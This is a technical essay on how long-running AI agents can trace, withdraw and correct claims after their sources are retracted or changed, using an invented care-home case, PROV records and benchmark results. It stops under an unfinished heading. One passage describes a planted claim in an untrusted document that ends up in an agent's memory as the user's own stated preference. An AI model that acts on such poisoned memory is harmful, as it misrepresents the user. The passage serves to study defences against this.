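# Retracting and correcting an AI agent's earlier claims after its sources change

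## When a source changes after an agent has relied on it

A long-running AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works on someone's behalf for weeks or months. It reads documents, queries databases, answers questions, sends messages and places orders, and it keeps a memory between sessions. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) contrasts such agents with question-answering systems because agents carry earlier decisions and constraints into later work, and so have to maintain and revise information across sessions.

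A *source* is one exact version of anything outside the agent that it took a fact from, such as a document, a database record, a tool result or a user's message. A *claim* is a statement that the agent stored or told someone. Sources change. Journals retract papers, suppliers raise prices, users move house, and clerks correct database entries that were always wrong. If the agent has already relied on the old version, somebody has to work out which of its earlier claims and actions still stand, and fix the rest.

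### How agents remember

The simplest memory is a complete record of messages and tool results, in order. It loses nothing, but over months it outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mem0* that longer windows only delay this problem. Memory systems therefore store a smaller record that a model has made from the history, and they differ in how they handle a new fact that contradicts an old one.

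Mem0 stores facts, short statements that a model extracts from each exchange. In the version that Chhikara and colleagues described, the model compared each new fact with the ten most similar stored ones, then added it, merged it into an existing fact, deleted a fact that it contradicted, or did nothing. The company behind Mem0 dropped that design in April 2026 because, according to its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting and deleting had sometimes destroyed information that mattered later. The current version only adds facts. When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts stay, and according to Mem0's documentation, the search step ranks the current one higher. It does not yet do so reliably. In the company's own results on BEAM, a benchmark of long conversation histories, contradiction resolution scored lowest of ten categories at a million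 tokens, with 35.7 against 64.1 overall. The new version also stores what the agent itself said or did, with the same weight as anything a user said, so it can retrieve an agent's mistaken claim as a fact months later.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores linked notes. Each note holds the original text plus model-written keywords, tags and a short description, and a new note gets links to similar ones. The model can also rewrite the description, keywords and tags of these neighbours when a new note is added, and the rewritten note replaces the old one. The method has no separate step for contradictions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) documents that, in the released code, the model decides in a single call whether to strengthen links and whether to update neighbours. So an outdated note may get a new description, or it may only get a link to the note that contradicts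 it.

Zep, which runs on the graph engine Graphiti, stores a time-stamped graph in which people and things are nodes and facts are the edges between them. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system also keeps the raw messages, with links in both directions between each message and the facts extracted from it. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep gives the old one an end date instead of deleting it, and prioritizes the newer one. Each fact has four timestamps, two on each of two timelines. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, calls these timelines valid time, when something happened or held in the world, and transaction time, when the system recorded it. Zep's documentation page *Facts* warns that these dates do not establish that a fact is true.

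All of these mechanisms deal with the old fact itself, not with what the agent has since derived from it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *MEMOREPAIR* that Mem0, A-MEM and Zep left most of the items derived from an invalidated source available for use. Few papers on graph memories, which might seem the natural place to fix this, address deleting edges, keeping versions of nodes, or who has the authority to rewrite a relation, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey.

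### An invented case: supplements in a care home

The following case is invented. In March a company that runs care homes asks its assistant whether a dietary supplement would reduce falls among residents. The assistant reads a trial report, a review that pools this trial with four others, and a supplier's price list. It draws two conclusions, emails a recommendation to three managers and orders 200 packs.

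| Label | What it is | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| T | Trial report | (source) |
| W | Four other trials | (known to the assistant only through V) |
| V | Review pooling T with W | T and W |
| P | Price list: 12 dollars a pack | (source) |
| C1 | "The supplement reduces falls" | T and V |
| C2 | "200 packs cost 2,400 dollars" | P |
| R | Email to three managers, repeating C1 and C2 | C1 and C2 |
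| Order | 200 packs | C1 and C2 |

The right-hand column lists each item's *support*, the sources and other items it depends on. A *dependency edge* is a recorded link between an item and something it depends on. An item's *provenance*, which database researchers also call lineage, is the full record of where it came from and what went into it. C1 and C2 are *derived items*, which are items in memory that the agent made from sources or other items. Summaries, plans and cached answers are also derived items.

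C1 looks better supported than it is. The assistant could list two sources for it, T and V, but V already includes T. The only *independent support* for C1, meaning support that does not depend on T, comes from W, which the assistant has seen only as part of the review's pooled result.

### Memory, messages and actions

Suppose C1 turns out to be unsound after the assistant has saved it to memory, three people have read it in an email, and 200 packs have been put in a storeroom because of it. The memory, the email and the packs each need a separate remedy.

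Memory is the easiest to correct, since the company controls it. The assistant can *withdraw* C1, taking it out of use while keeping its record, and then attempt *re-derivation*, working the conclusion out again from the sources that are still valid. Neither step informs the managers, who have read the email, may have forwarded it, and will go on believing it until another message corrects it. Repairing only memory also creates a new inconsistency, because a fourth manager who asks in October will get a different answer from the one the first three are still acting on. The order for the packs has gone through and residents may have used some of them, so the remaining option is a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the effect of one that can't simply be reversed, such as returning the unopened packs for credit.

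*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar separation into a memory protocol. In the paper's example, a faulty lookup leads a customer-service agent to believe that an order qualifies for a refund. When the agent retracts the belief, the protocol follows the dependency edges and treats each kind of item differently. It revokes beliefs, and it quarantines summaries and profiles until the agent can rebuild them from surviving sources. If a tool action is reversible, the protocol logs a compensation that someone still has to carry out. Otherwise, it records a leaked effect. The paper groups emails with refunds and bookings as things that nobody can take back. Nobody can unsend an email, but its reader can still learn that it was wrong, which is a good reason to handle messages separately from other actions.

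### Correction, retraction and supersession

In September the journal retracts T, and the supplier raises the price to 13 dollars a pack. Both changes leave the assistant with an outdated source, but they call for different responses. A system that only marks old facts as old would treat them alike.

A *retraction* is a declaration that people should no longer rely on a source or claim. It does not by itself imply that the opposite is true. A *correction* replaces a source or claim that was wrong when its author made it. *Supersession* replaces one that was right at the time but no longer is, because the world has changed. In each case, an item becomes *stale* if the system still stores or serves it as current after its support has failed or a replacement has arrived. Often nobody announces the change, and *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation.

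Logicians have long distinguished correction from supersession. Research on belief revision had started from the AGM postulates (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), a set of rules for how a rational agent should fit a new fact into its existing beliefs. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that no single set of rules fits every application. They distinguish *revision*, which adds new information about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, which brings the record up to date after the world has changed, as with the instruction to increase an employee's salary by 5 percent.

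Revision and update can give different results from identical inputs. Suppose the assistant knows only that a delivery is in storeroom A or storeroom B. If a carer reports that it was never in A, the assistant should revise its beliefs and conclude that the delivery is in B. If instead the carer reports having just emptied A, the assistant should update its beliefs, but it can't conclude anything about B because the delivery may have been in A until then. In symbols, both cases start from A ∨ B and take in ¬A. Revision yields ¬A ∧ B, while update yields only ¬A.

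The price of the supplement has the same ambiguity. If the supplier raised it in September, C2 was true in March and an update is enough. If the supplier writes that the March list contained a misprint and a pack already cost 13 dollars, C2 was wrong from the start, the managers approved a figure 200 dollars too low, and they are owed a correction. The new price is 13 dollars in both cases, so the agent needs dates to tell them apart. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an agent that records the source and time of each observation can distinguish recovering its history from adapting to a changed world. Zep's two clocks serve this purpose for prices and addresses.

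Unlike wrong facts, superseded ones are still useful for answering questions about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The agent should stop using the Sydney record to suggest restaurants and should re-examine its assumptions about the user's commute, but "Sydney" is still the right answer to a question about where the user used to live. Similarly, a company auditing its March spending still needs the 12-dollar price.

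### What the retraction does to C1

The retraction of T is harder to classify because it supplies no replacement value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits John Pollock with distinguishing two kinds of defeaters, which take away reasons for a belief. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite. An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, without indicating whether the conclusion is true. The retraction of T undercuts C1, whereas a large new trial that found no fewer falls among people taking the supplement would rebut it.

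Mem0's original design and Zep both check whether a new fact contradicts a stored one. "The journal has retracted T" does not contradict "the supplement reduces falls", because both can be true. Even a perfect contradiction check could therefore leave C1 unchanged. To flag C1, the system needs a record that C1 was based on T.

Given that link, the retraction weakens C1 as far back as March, because whatever was wrong with T was already wrong when the assistant read it. T entered C1 twice, once directly and once through V, so the managers approved the purchase on weaker evidence than the email led them to think. C1 may still hold, on less evidence, if the four trials in W show fewer falls when someone pools them without T. Until then, the assistant should tell the managers that the evidence has weakened. Telling them "the supplement does not work" would be another unsupported claim.

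The price rise, by contrast, does not make the March email wrong, because 200 packs did cost 2,400 dollars then. The next order will cost 2,600 dollars, so any budget in the agent's memory that still uses 12 dollars a pack needs changing. Nobody has to send the managers a correction, although anyone planning a reorder would want to know the new price.

So the two changes have different *cascades*. A cascade is the set of items that a failed source affects through dependency edges. The retraction affects V, C1, half of the email and the reason for the order. Withdrawing C2 as well, because it is in the same email, would be *over-invalidation*, which means withdrawing something that is still valid. Leaving in place a nutrition plan that the assistant had built on C1 would be *under-invalidation*.

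Lin and colleagues quantify both errors in a small worked example. A plan covers one project that may or may not be finished, another that may or may not have a valid audit receipt, and a joint release that needs both. The four combinations are equally likely. A wrong decision adds a loss of 1/4 for either single project and 1/2 for the release. Then a notice invalidates the receipt. An agent that leaves its plan alone has an expected loss of 1/4, because it wrongly trusts the receipt in half the cases (1/2 × 1/4) and wrongly goes ahead with the release in a quarter of cases (1/4 × 1/2). An agent that resets everything gets the receipt and the release right but needlessly repeats finished work half the time, for an expected loss of 1/8. Changing only the receipt gives an expected loss of zero. The weights are arbitrary, and with different ones, resetting everything could produce a higher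 loss than leaving the plan alone.

Putting the care-home case right takes the following steps:

1. Record, back in March, what C1, C2, the email and the order each rested on.
2. Notice in September that the journal has retracted T and that the supplier has changed P.
3. Trace what each change affects, through dependency edges where the assistant recorded them and through ordinary prose where it did not.
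4. Repair the memory by withdrawing items, re-reading sources or working conclusions out again.
5. Decide which people to tell and how soon, then write the correction and get it to them.
6. Reverse the order or offset its effects.
7. Test the whole procedure, including whether it leaves the March price alone.

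## Recording what each statement and action rested on

In March, when nobody knows which source will fail, the assistant has to record what each of its statements and actions rests on. By September, the session in which it read T, V and P is over, and somebody has to use the wording of old notes and emails to reconstruct anything it did not record.

### What a record should contain

For each claim, the assistant should store the wording, the time, the exact version of every source and any items it used from memory. For each message, it should also store the recipients and the claims the message repeats. For each action, it should store the claims that justified it and whatever would help someone reverse it, such as the supplier's order number.

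The exact version matters because a web address usually leads to the current page. If the assistant kept only the address of the price list, it would find 13 dollars in September and couldn't tell whether the price had risen or it had made a mistake in March. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can show that the page has changed, but the assistant needs a saved copy to see what the page used to contain.

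*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that agents track five properties of each record separately: where it came from, what it depends on, what kind of statement it is, when it holds, and who may see it. An example shows why the kind of statement matters. An agent reads an untrusted document containing a planted claim that the user prefers public disclosure. A background summary turns this claim into an entry in the user's profile, and in a later session the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." Under the paper's rules, an agent may store unverified material and form hypotheses from it, but may never relabel it as something the user said.

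The evidence for this design is still limited. He and Yu tested their checker on 24 hand-written cases, without a language model. It released none of the 19 unsafe statements without qualification and kept all five supported ones, while a simpler rule that only tagged items with their source released 18 of the 19. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) reports that working agents made consistent gains on two benchmarks of long conversations with a memory that keeps each entry's provenance and role.

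### The care-home case in PROV

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, is a standard vocabulary for such records. It describes provenance in terms of *entities* (things, such as documents and claims), *activities* (things that happen over a period, such as a research session) and *agents* (whoever is responsible). Here is the March record in its notation, slightly shortened. Names that start with "ex:" are made up for this case.

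```
agent(assistant, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])

entity(T-v1,    [ ex:what="trial report", ex:hash="a41f" ])
entity(W,       [ ex:what="four other trials", ex:read="no" ])
entity(V-v1,    [ ex:what="review", ex:hash="07be" ])
entity(P-march, [ ex:what="price list", ex:hash="c93d" ])
wasDerivedFrom(V-v1, T-v1, [ prov:type='prov:PrimarySource' ])
wasDerivedFrom(V-v1, W,    [ prov:type='prov:PrimarySource' ])

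activity(research, 2026-03-02T10:00:00, 2026-03-02T10:20:00)
wasAssociatedWith(research, assistant, -)
used(research, T-v1, 2026-03-02T10:02:00)
used(research, V-v1, 2026-03-02T10:06:00)
used(research, P-march, 2026-03-02T10:11:00)

entity(C1, [ ex:text="The supplement reduces falls" ])
entity(C2, [ ex:text="200 packs cost 2,400 dollars" ])
wasGeneratedBy(C1, research, 2026-03-02T10:18:00)
wasGeneratedBy(C2, research, 2026-03-02T10:19:00)
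wasDerivedFrom(C1, T-v1)
wasDerivedFrom(C1, V-v1)
wasDerivedFrom(C2, P-march)

entity(R, [ ex:what="email", ex:to="manager-1, manager-2, manager-3" ])
wasGeneratedBy(R, -, 2026-03-02T10:30:00)
wasDerivedFrom(R, C1)
wasDerivedFrom(R, C2)

activity(order, 2026-03-02T10:40:00, -, [ ex:packs="200" ])
used(order, C1, -)
used(order, C2, -)
```

The dependency edges are the "wasDerivedFrom" lines and the two "used" lines at the end. The order is an activity, and PROV allows derivation only between entities, so the order needs "used" instead.

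In September the assistant can add the new price list, record it as a revision of the old one, and mark the old one as invalid with "wasInvalidatedBy". W3C defines invalidation as the start of an entity's destruction, cessation or expiry, and any use of the entity has to come before it. This suits the price list, which was right until September, but it suits the retraction poorly, because an invalidation dated September would make the assistant's use of T in March look sound. PROV has no relation for a source that was defective all along, so the company would have to add its own attribute recording the kind of change and the date from which the fault applies.

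PROV also lets a set of provenance statements, called a *bundle*, be an entity with its own author. This is useful when a model writes the edges, since they may be wrong and someone may later want to know which model produced them.

### Three ways to find the edges

The vocabulary doesn't cover how the assistant learns that C1 depends on T and not on P, and W3C explicitly declines to specify when a derivation exists. The assistant could learn of the dependency in roughly three ways.

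The simplest method is to log everything the agent read before it made the claim. The software around the model can do this without relying on the model, so the log has few gaps. But it records use, which is a weaker relation than derivation. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting does not derive from that paint, even though the activity used it. In the care-home case, the log links all three sources to both conclusions, so retracting T would also mean retracting C2, a statement about prices. Over months, as one session's outputs become the next session's inputs, nearly everything is recorded as depending on nearly everything else.

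A second option is to store what the agent cites. This gives a short list that a person can check, but it misses uncited sources that shaped the claim and includes citations that the model attached to the wrong source. It also tends to omit the sources that a cited document relies on. For example, an email that cites only the review doesn't show that the review contains T.

The third option is to ask which sources the assistant would not make the claim without. This is closest to what a repair needs, but asking about one source at a time gives a misleading answer for C1. The review still shows fewer falls without T, and the trial still does without V, so neither source looks necessary and the list is empty. To avoid this, the assistant would have to test combinations of sources, of which there are 1,024 for ten sources, or first work out what else each removal affects, so that removing T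 also removes the pooled result that includes it. The answer is also a model's judgment, which can be wrong. However, the question can reveal a claim that the assistant would still make without any of the sources. Such a claim probably comes from the model's training, which neither a log nor a citation list would show.

It seems best to combine them. Logging takes little effort, so the assistant can keep "used" edges for everything and "wasDerivedFrom" edges for what it judges to matter. After a retraction, it would normally follow the "wasDerivedFrom" edges and fall back on the "used" edges when a missed item could hurt someone. Recovering edges later from text alone is harder than logging them at the time.

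### How often citations are wrong

Citations in AI answers are unreliable, though how unreliable depends a lot on the system and on what one counts. If they were reliable, the second option would be enough for most purposes.

The newest figure for Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, comes from Petrova (2026), *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, which reports an analysis in which one in nine claims lacked support in the cited sources. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* covers an earlier analysis by the startup Oumi. In that analysis, the linked pages did not fully support 56 percent of the correct answers after Google moved to Gemini 3, up from 37 percent with Gemini 2, even though accuracy had improved. The two results may be closer than they look, because Oumi had a model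 check each sentence of an overview against its sources, and a single unsupported sentence means the answer is not fully supported. If each claim independently has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims has a 56 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

Longer reports do worse at citing sources that support their claims. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several agents search the web and pass notes to an orchestrator that writes a report. The cited sources supported 58.7 percent of the claims that needed a citation (a measure called citation recall) for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

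Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with its own inputs to find where citations went wrong. A sentence could fail by having no support in the inputs, relying on an uncited input, having no citation itself, or having only some of the citations it needed. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and most of those were lost or incomplete citations rather than invented content. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the documents behind them. TrajectoryKit mostly failed by attaching invented statistics to real sources.

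The method applies a version of the survival question, using a second model as judge. It collects every passage that supports a sentence, removes the uncited ones, and tests whether the rest still support it. On 50 sentences, it matched human annotators' verdict 76 percent of the time, so it would be a useful source of edges but shouldn't be trusted alone. Two small changes to AI-Q each raised recall by about five points. One gave the orchestrator raw excerpts instead of notes, and the other instructed it not to use uncited information.

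Checking that a cited document exists catches few bad citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents, of which only about 0.7 percent were invented. Of the real ones, 15.9 percent pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. Invented references were a more prominent complaint in March 2025, when Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described 1,600 queries to eight search tools, which fabricated links and cited syndicated or copied versions of news articles. A copy is a bad source to record for an agent that has to follow corrections, because the publisher may correct only the original.

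A missing citation leads to under-invalidation, because the claim stays in use when its uncited source fails. A wrong citation can cause the same error, and can also cause the claim to be withdrawn when an irrelevant source fails. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark traces a claim to its citation, then to the cited passage, and then to the reliability of the source.

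### Why C1 has only one source

Even an accurate list of sources leaves out how they combine. Database researchers met this problem when tracing the rows of a query result back to the input rows. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) replaced the list with a polynomial in which each input is a letter. A plus sign joins alternative derivations, any one of which is enough, and a multiplication sign joins inputs that a derivation needs together.

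In their example, two output rows have the same list of contributors, r and s. Their polynomials are different:

- first row: 2r² + rs
- second row: 2s² + rs

The first row has three derivations, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s together. If r turns out to be untrustworthy, we can set it to zero. The first row then becomes 0, which means nothing supports it, while the second becomes 2s² and is still supported. The list {r, s} is the same for both rows, so it can't show this difference.

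In the care-home case, either T or V would give C1, and V needs both T and W:

- C1 = T + V
- V = T · W
- so C1 = T + T · W

Every term contains T. In ordinary polynomials the expression stays as it is, because Green and colleagues want to count the derivations, and there are two. If we only need to know whether C1 has support, we can read plus as "or" and times as "and". The expression then becomes "T, or T and W", which is true exactly when T is true, so it reduces to T. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes a more general algebra that also reduces the expression to T, because it drops any product that only adds factors to another product in the sum. Dropping only the coefficients and exponents would leave T and T · W as separate terms.

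The reduction is mainly useful in March, before the journal retracts T, when the managers could have seen from the reduced form that their two sources amounted to one. After the retraction, anyone can set T to zero in the unreduced polynomial and get 0 + 0 · W = 0. He and Yu reach the same result with a graph. They count two items as independent only if their original sources do not overlap, and the trial report and the review both rest on T. Either method works only if the assistant recorded that the review includes T. If it had stored the review as an original source, C1 would appear to have two independent sources under both methods.

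A value of zero means only that no recorded derivation survives. If the assistant later obtains the four other trials and finds fewer falls in them alone, C1 gains a third term and becomes T + T · W + W. Setting T to zero then leaves W. The polynomial doesn't measure how strong the remaining evidence is, because four small trials and four large ones would both be recorded as W.

### Tether: recording edges during conversation

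The polynomials require a database engine to have recorded every step. But an agent picks up its facts from conversation, where nobody states which facts depend on which others. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tether, a memory system for this situation, and FALLOUT, a benchmark to test it.

In one example, an assistant publishes software after checking that it passes verification. In session 1 the user pastes a list of components. The library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which depends on the signing key onyx v4. The assistant checks all three, and they pass. In session 23 the user mentions that someone has revoked onyx v4, and in session 29 asks the assistant to publish grouse v2. The assistant searches its memory for "grouse" and finds the passing verdict, which was correct when stored, but nothing about onyx. It then publishes a library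 that now fails verification.

In session 1 the verdict and the reasons for it were in the same conversation. By session 23 the notice named only the key, and nothing in view linked it to grouse. Wang and colleagues describe this as local derivation and non-local invalidation. They also show why a more capable model would not solve the problem. Two memories can be identical except that in one of them the key has failed. If the search returns the same records from both, the agent has to make the same decision in both, so whether it publishes or holds back, it will be wrong in one of them. Its only safe option is to run the check again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

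Tether adds one field, "derived_from", to a plain memory of single facts, which the paper calls Flat. After each session, a model writes to memory, given the transcript and a few retrieved records. When it records a verdict, it also fills in "derived_from" with the exact versions that the verdict rests on.

Tether withdraws verdicts when the agent reads from the store. Before it returns any record, a short program goes through all the edges in the store. The program treats a version as bad if its own check failed or is unsettled, or if the store contains a reference to a higher version of the same object. Any passing verdict that depends on a bad version, however many steps away, reaches the agent as "null", meaning unsettled. The stored record does not change. The agent never sees the edges, so it finds only that there is no passing verdict, and checks again.

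FALLOUT generates artificial software, research and manufacturing worlds whose objects depend on one another. A simulated user, whose instructions do not mention the hypothesis, talks to an agent over 24 to 33 sessions. The dependencies appear in records pasted into the conversation. Failures come at least five sessions later. Some are reported in notices that name only the object at fault, and the agent finds the others through its own checks. All the memory systems receive the same recorded conversations. The agent can then check an object, which returns only pass or fail, and decides whether to publish it or hold it back. The main dataset has 60 worlds and 2,903 such decisions.

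The table gives results for the main dataset, where the agent was instructed to reuse what was already established in its memory. "Failures upstream" are objects that fail because something they depend on has failed.

| Memory | Objects with a failure upstream that the agent published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Flat (facts without edges) | 61.9% | 0.27 |
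| Mem0 (older design) | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti (Zep) | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Flat with global flush | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The agent published 844 of the 1,364 affected objects with Flat and 4 with Tether. With Flat, the share it published rose from 55 percent for objects one step from the failure to 71 percent for those three or more steps away. When the agent decided from a stale verdict with no record of the failed ancestor in view, it published 645 times out of 657. Even with such a record in view, it published 199 times out of 318, so retrieving more records is only a partial remedy.

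Tether needed 2.54 checks per request, 37 percent fewer than the 4.05 needed to check everything. Most of the safety of A-MEM and Graphiti came from an agent that rechecked nearly everything anyway.

The comparison with the global flush best shows the value of edges. A global flush treats every verdict from before the latest failure as unsettled, so it needs no edges. It was as safe as Tether but required 32 percent more checks, because it also rechecked unaffected objects. In this experiment, then, edges improved efficiency but not safety. A flush may be good enough for an agent whose checks take few resources and whose failures are rare, but if notices arrive every week, using a flush is close to having no memory.

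Wang and colleagues also tried other uses of the same edges. Showing the agent the records upstream of each verdict saved some checks but raised unsafe publications to 2.6 percent. Writing the withdrawals permanently into the store raised them to 2.0 percent, partly because the writing model later treated those values as if someone had reported them. It also left more failed objects marked as passing.

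### Where Tether fails

In the main dataset, users stated dependencies in the same message that asked for the check. Real conversations are messier, so Wang and colleagues built a variant in which the dependencies could arrive in a separate session. Edge recall, the share of true edges that the store holds at the end, was 1.000 when the dependencies came with the request. It fell to .840 when they came before the verdict and to .658 when they came after it. Unsafe publications of objects with an upstream failure rose from 0.6 percent to 9.4 percent in the first case and 22.1 percent in the second.

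Missing edges account for almost all of the failing objects that the agent published. It published 40 of the 81 failing objects whose chain was missing an edge, but only 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete. When the dependencies came first, the writing model recorded all 274 edges whose supporting fact was among the records in view and none of the 52 whose fact was not. When they came last, it often stored the new fact without updating the old verdict's "derived_from" field. If edges are incomplete and even one failing publication would be unacceptable, the paper recommends that the agent verify everything.

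The problem is worse with weaker models. Tether let through 11 percent of the objects with a failure upstream when Qwen3.5-27B was both writer and agent, and 30 percent when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was. About half of the objects let through with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lacked an edge. For the rest, the model had never recorded the failure, typically because the user had mentioned it while asking for something else. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Tether let through 0.6 percent, so the result does not depend on one model.

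The third test used 24 real security advisories for libraries in the programming language Go. The dependencies came from real library files, and the writing model recovered 99.4 percent of the edges between versions. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent published 62 percent of the objects with a failure upstream when using Flat, and none when using Tether. When the user mentioned the advisory in passing and gave only a range of affected versions, both memories usually failed to mark those versions as failing. The agent then published about two thirds of the directly affected versions with either memory. With Tether it still withheld every object further downstream, but only because of a rule that applied when a higher version of the faulty module was already on record. Without that rule, it published 54 percent of them.

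The higher-version rule therefore accounts for some of the success in that test. But in the main experiment it also withdrew 9.6 percent of the verdicts that were still correct, and a fresh passing check does not stop it from withdrawing them again at the next reading.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the care home. FALLOUT's verdicts are pass or fail, its dependencies are explicit, and an object fails if anything it depends on fails. Written as a polynomial, "derived_from" is a single product with no plus signs, so it can't represent alternative support. Tether would therefore withdraw C1 when T failed, even if a second, independent trial supported C1. He and Yu avoid this by storing each complete set of support separately and keeping the claim while at least one set survives, but they have not tested this with a language model.

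### Cost, privacy and level of detail

The edges themselves take little space. In Tether, each takes about 80 bytes, and together they make up 11 percent of the store. The writing model used 21 percent more tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that Tether uses fewer tokens overall than checking everything if each check takes more than about 5,400 tokens, and that this threshold is lower when the same memory serves more requests. Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management* gives a somewhat higher overhead, about 30 percent, for storing full provenance graphs in the database system ORCHESTRA. Saved copies of sources are likely to take far more space than edges or provenance graphs.

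A larger drawback may be that the record brings back detail that summarizing removed. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a tension between the compact memory that helps an agent work and the source links, retrieval context and later uses that someone needs to audit it. Tether addresses this by keeping the edges in the store and out of the context window, so they take up none of the model's attention.

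Provenance can also reveal information that the claim does not. Suppose the assistant had recommended the supplement partly because of one resident's fall history. The edge from C1 to that history would reveal that the history exists, even to a manager with no right to read it. W3C refers to restricted documents by identifier only, which hides their contents. Where policy requires it, He and Yu's system also gives the same reply whether a record is missing or off limits, because a refusal such as "I may not show you that" would reveal that the record exists. If the resident asks for deletion, the system replaces the source with a marker that it is no longer available. The assistant can still see that C1 depended on something, but it can't derive C1 from that source again. Recipient lists are also personal data, and a company that deletes them after 30 days will not know in September whom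 to correct.

How detailed the record should be depends on what is likely to change. The retraction affects all of T, so an edge to the whole document is enough. If the supplier corrects one line in a list of 300 products, an edge to the whole list would put every price in doubt. The assistant should also record what supports each sentence of the email, so that it can withdraw C1 without withdrawing C2.

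An assistant can keep more detailed records more easily if it summarizes each document separately before combining them. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 3.8 percent of excerpts from single documents and 62 percent of sentences in summaries of several search results.

Tether's results favor including an edge when the assistant is unsure whether it belongs in the record. When Wang and colleagues deleted 20 percent of the edges at random, unsafe publications of objects with a failure upstream rose to 21.2 percent. Adding 20 percent false edges left safety unchanged and raised the number of checks per unaffected object from 0.15 to 0.30. The agent there can resolve a false edge with one more check, but in the care home a false edge could lead the assistant to send three managers a correction they did not need. The assistant should therefore recheck a doubtful claim before it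 writes to anyone.

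## Noticing that a source has changed

In September the assistant still has to find out that the journal has retracted T and that the supplier has changed P. Someone may publish a notice, or the assistant may recheck the source and find it different. It may also receive a message that contradicts something in its memory, or one that only implies a change, which is the hardest sign to notice. An agent that works for months needs to watch for all four signs, because watching for only one would miss changes that another would reveal.

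### Notices and re-checks

The assistant learns the most from a notice, which usually gives the source, the date and the kind of change. The assistant can subscribe to a supplier's mailing list or to security advisories, and it can look up papers in the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes. But a notice helps only if someone publishes it where the assistant looks, and a supplier that fixes a misprint on its website may not tell anyone. Notices also tend to name only the source at fault, so the retraction of T probably won't mention V.

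Re-checking a source can catch unannounced edits. The assistant fetches the source again and compares its version number or hash with the one it stored earlier. A version number works only if the publisher remembers to change it. A hash changes with any edit, including a new advertisement in the margin, so the assistant should hash only the text or table it used. Neither method detects a change outside the file, such as when a journal posts a retraction on a separate page without altering the paper's PDF, or when a regulator redefines a term the document uses. Comparing the old and new text can show that a figure changed from 12 dollars to 13, but it doesn't explain why.

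Pages also disappear. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, cite a study in which up to 14 percent of the links in search engines were broken. A failed request might mean that the publisher withdrew the page, moved it, put it behind a login or had a temporary server fault. Some sites redirect requests for a missing page to the home page, which a careless program would record as an edit. The assistant shouldn't treat a failed request or a redirect as a retraction. It can check its saved copy to see what it relied on, try again later, search for a new address, and mark the claim as unconfirmed in the meantime.

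### How often to check

Suppose a source changes at random at an average rate λ, and the assistant checks it every τ days. The chance that the stored copy still matches the source t days after a check is e^(−λt). Averaged over the whole interval, the share of time for which the copy is current is

(1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

For a source that changes every 90 days on average, λ is 1/90, which gives:

| Time between checks | Share of time the copy is current |
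|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.4% |
| 7 days | 96.2% |
| 30 days | 85.0% |
| 90 days | 63.2% |

When checks are frequent, the share of time the agent's copy is out of date is roughly λτ/2, where λ is the rate at which the source changes and τ is the time between checks, so checking twice as often halves it. If the agent checks only as often as the source changes on average, its copy is up to date just 63 percent of the time, because some intervals contain no change, others contain several, and every change goes unnoticed until the next check.

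Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this formula for the copies of web pages that a search engine keeps. To test the assumption of random changes, they visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted distribution. They could not measure how often the fastest pages changed, because they visited only once a day, or the slowest, because four months was too short. The formula fits badly when a source changes on a schedule. If the supplier issues its price list on the first of each month, one check on the second is better than several at random times.

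For T, the delay matters more than the long-run share because a journal normally retracts a paper only once. With monthly checks, the assistant would learn of the retraction about 15 days late on average, during which it could repeat C1 to a fourth manager. Checking just before it reuses C1 would remove most of this risk.

### Dividing a limited number of checks

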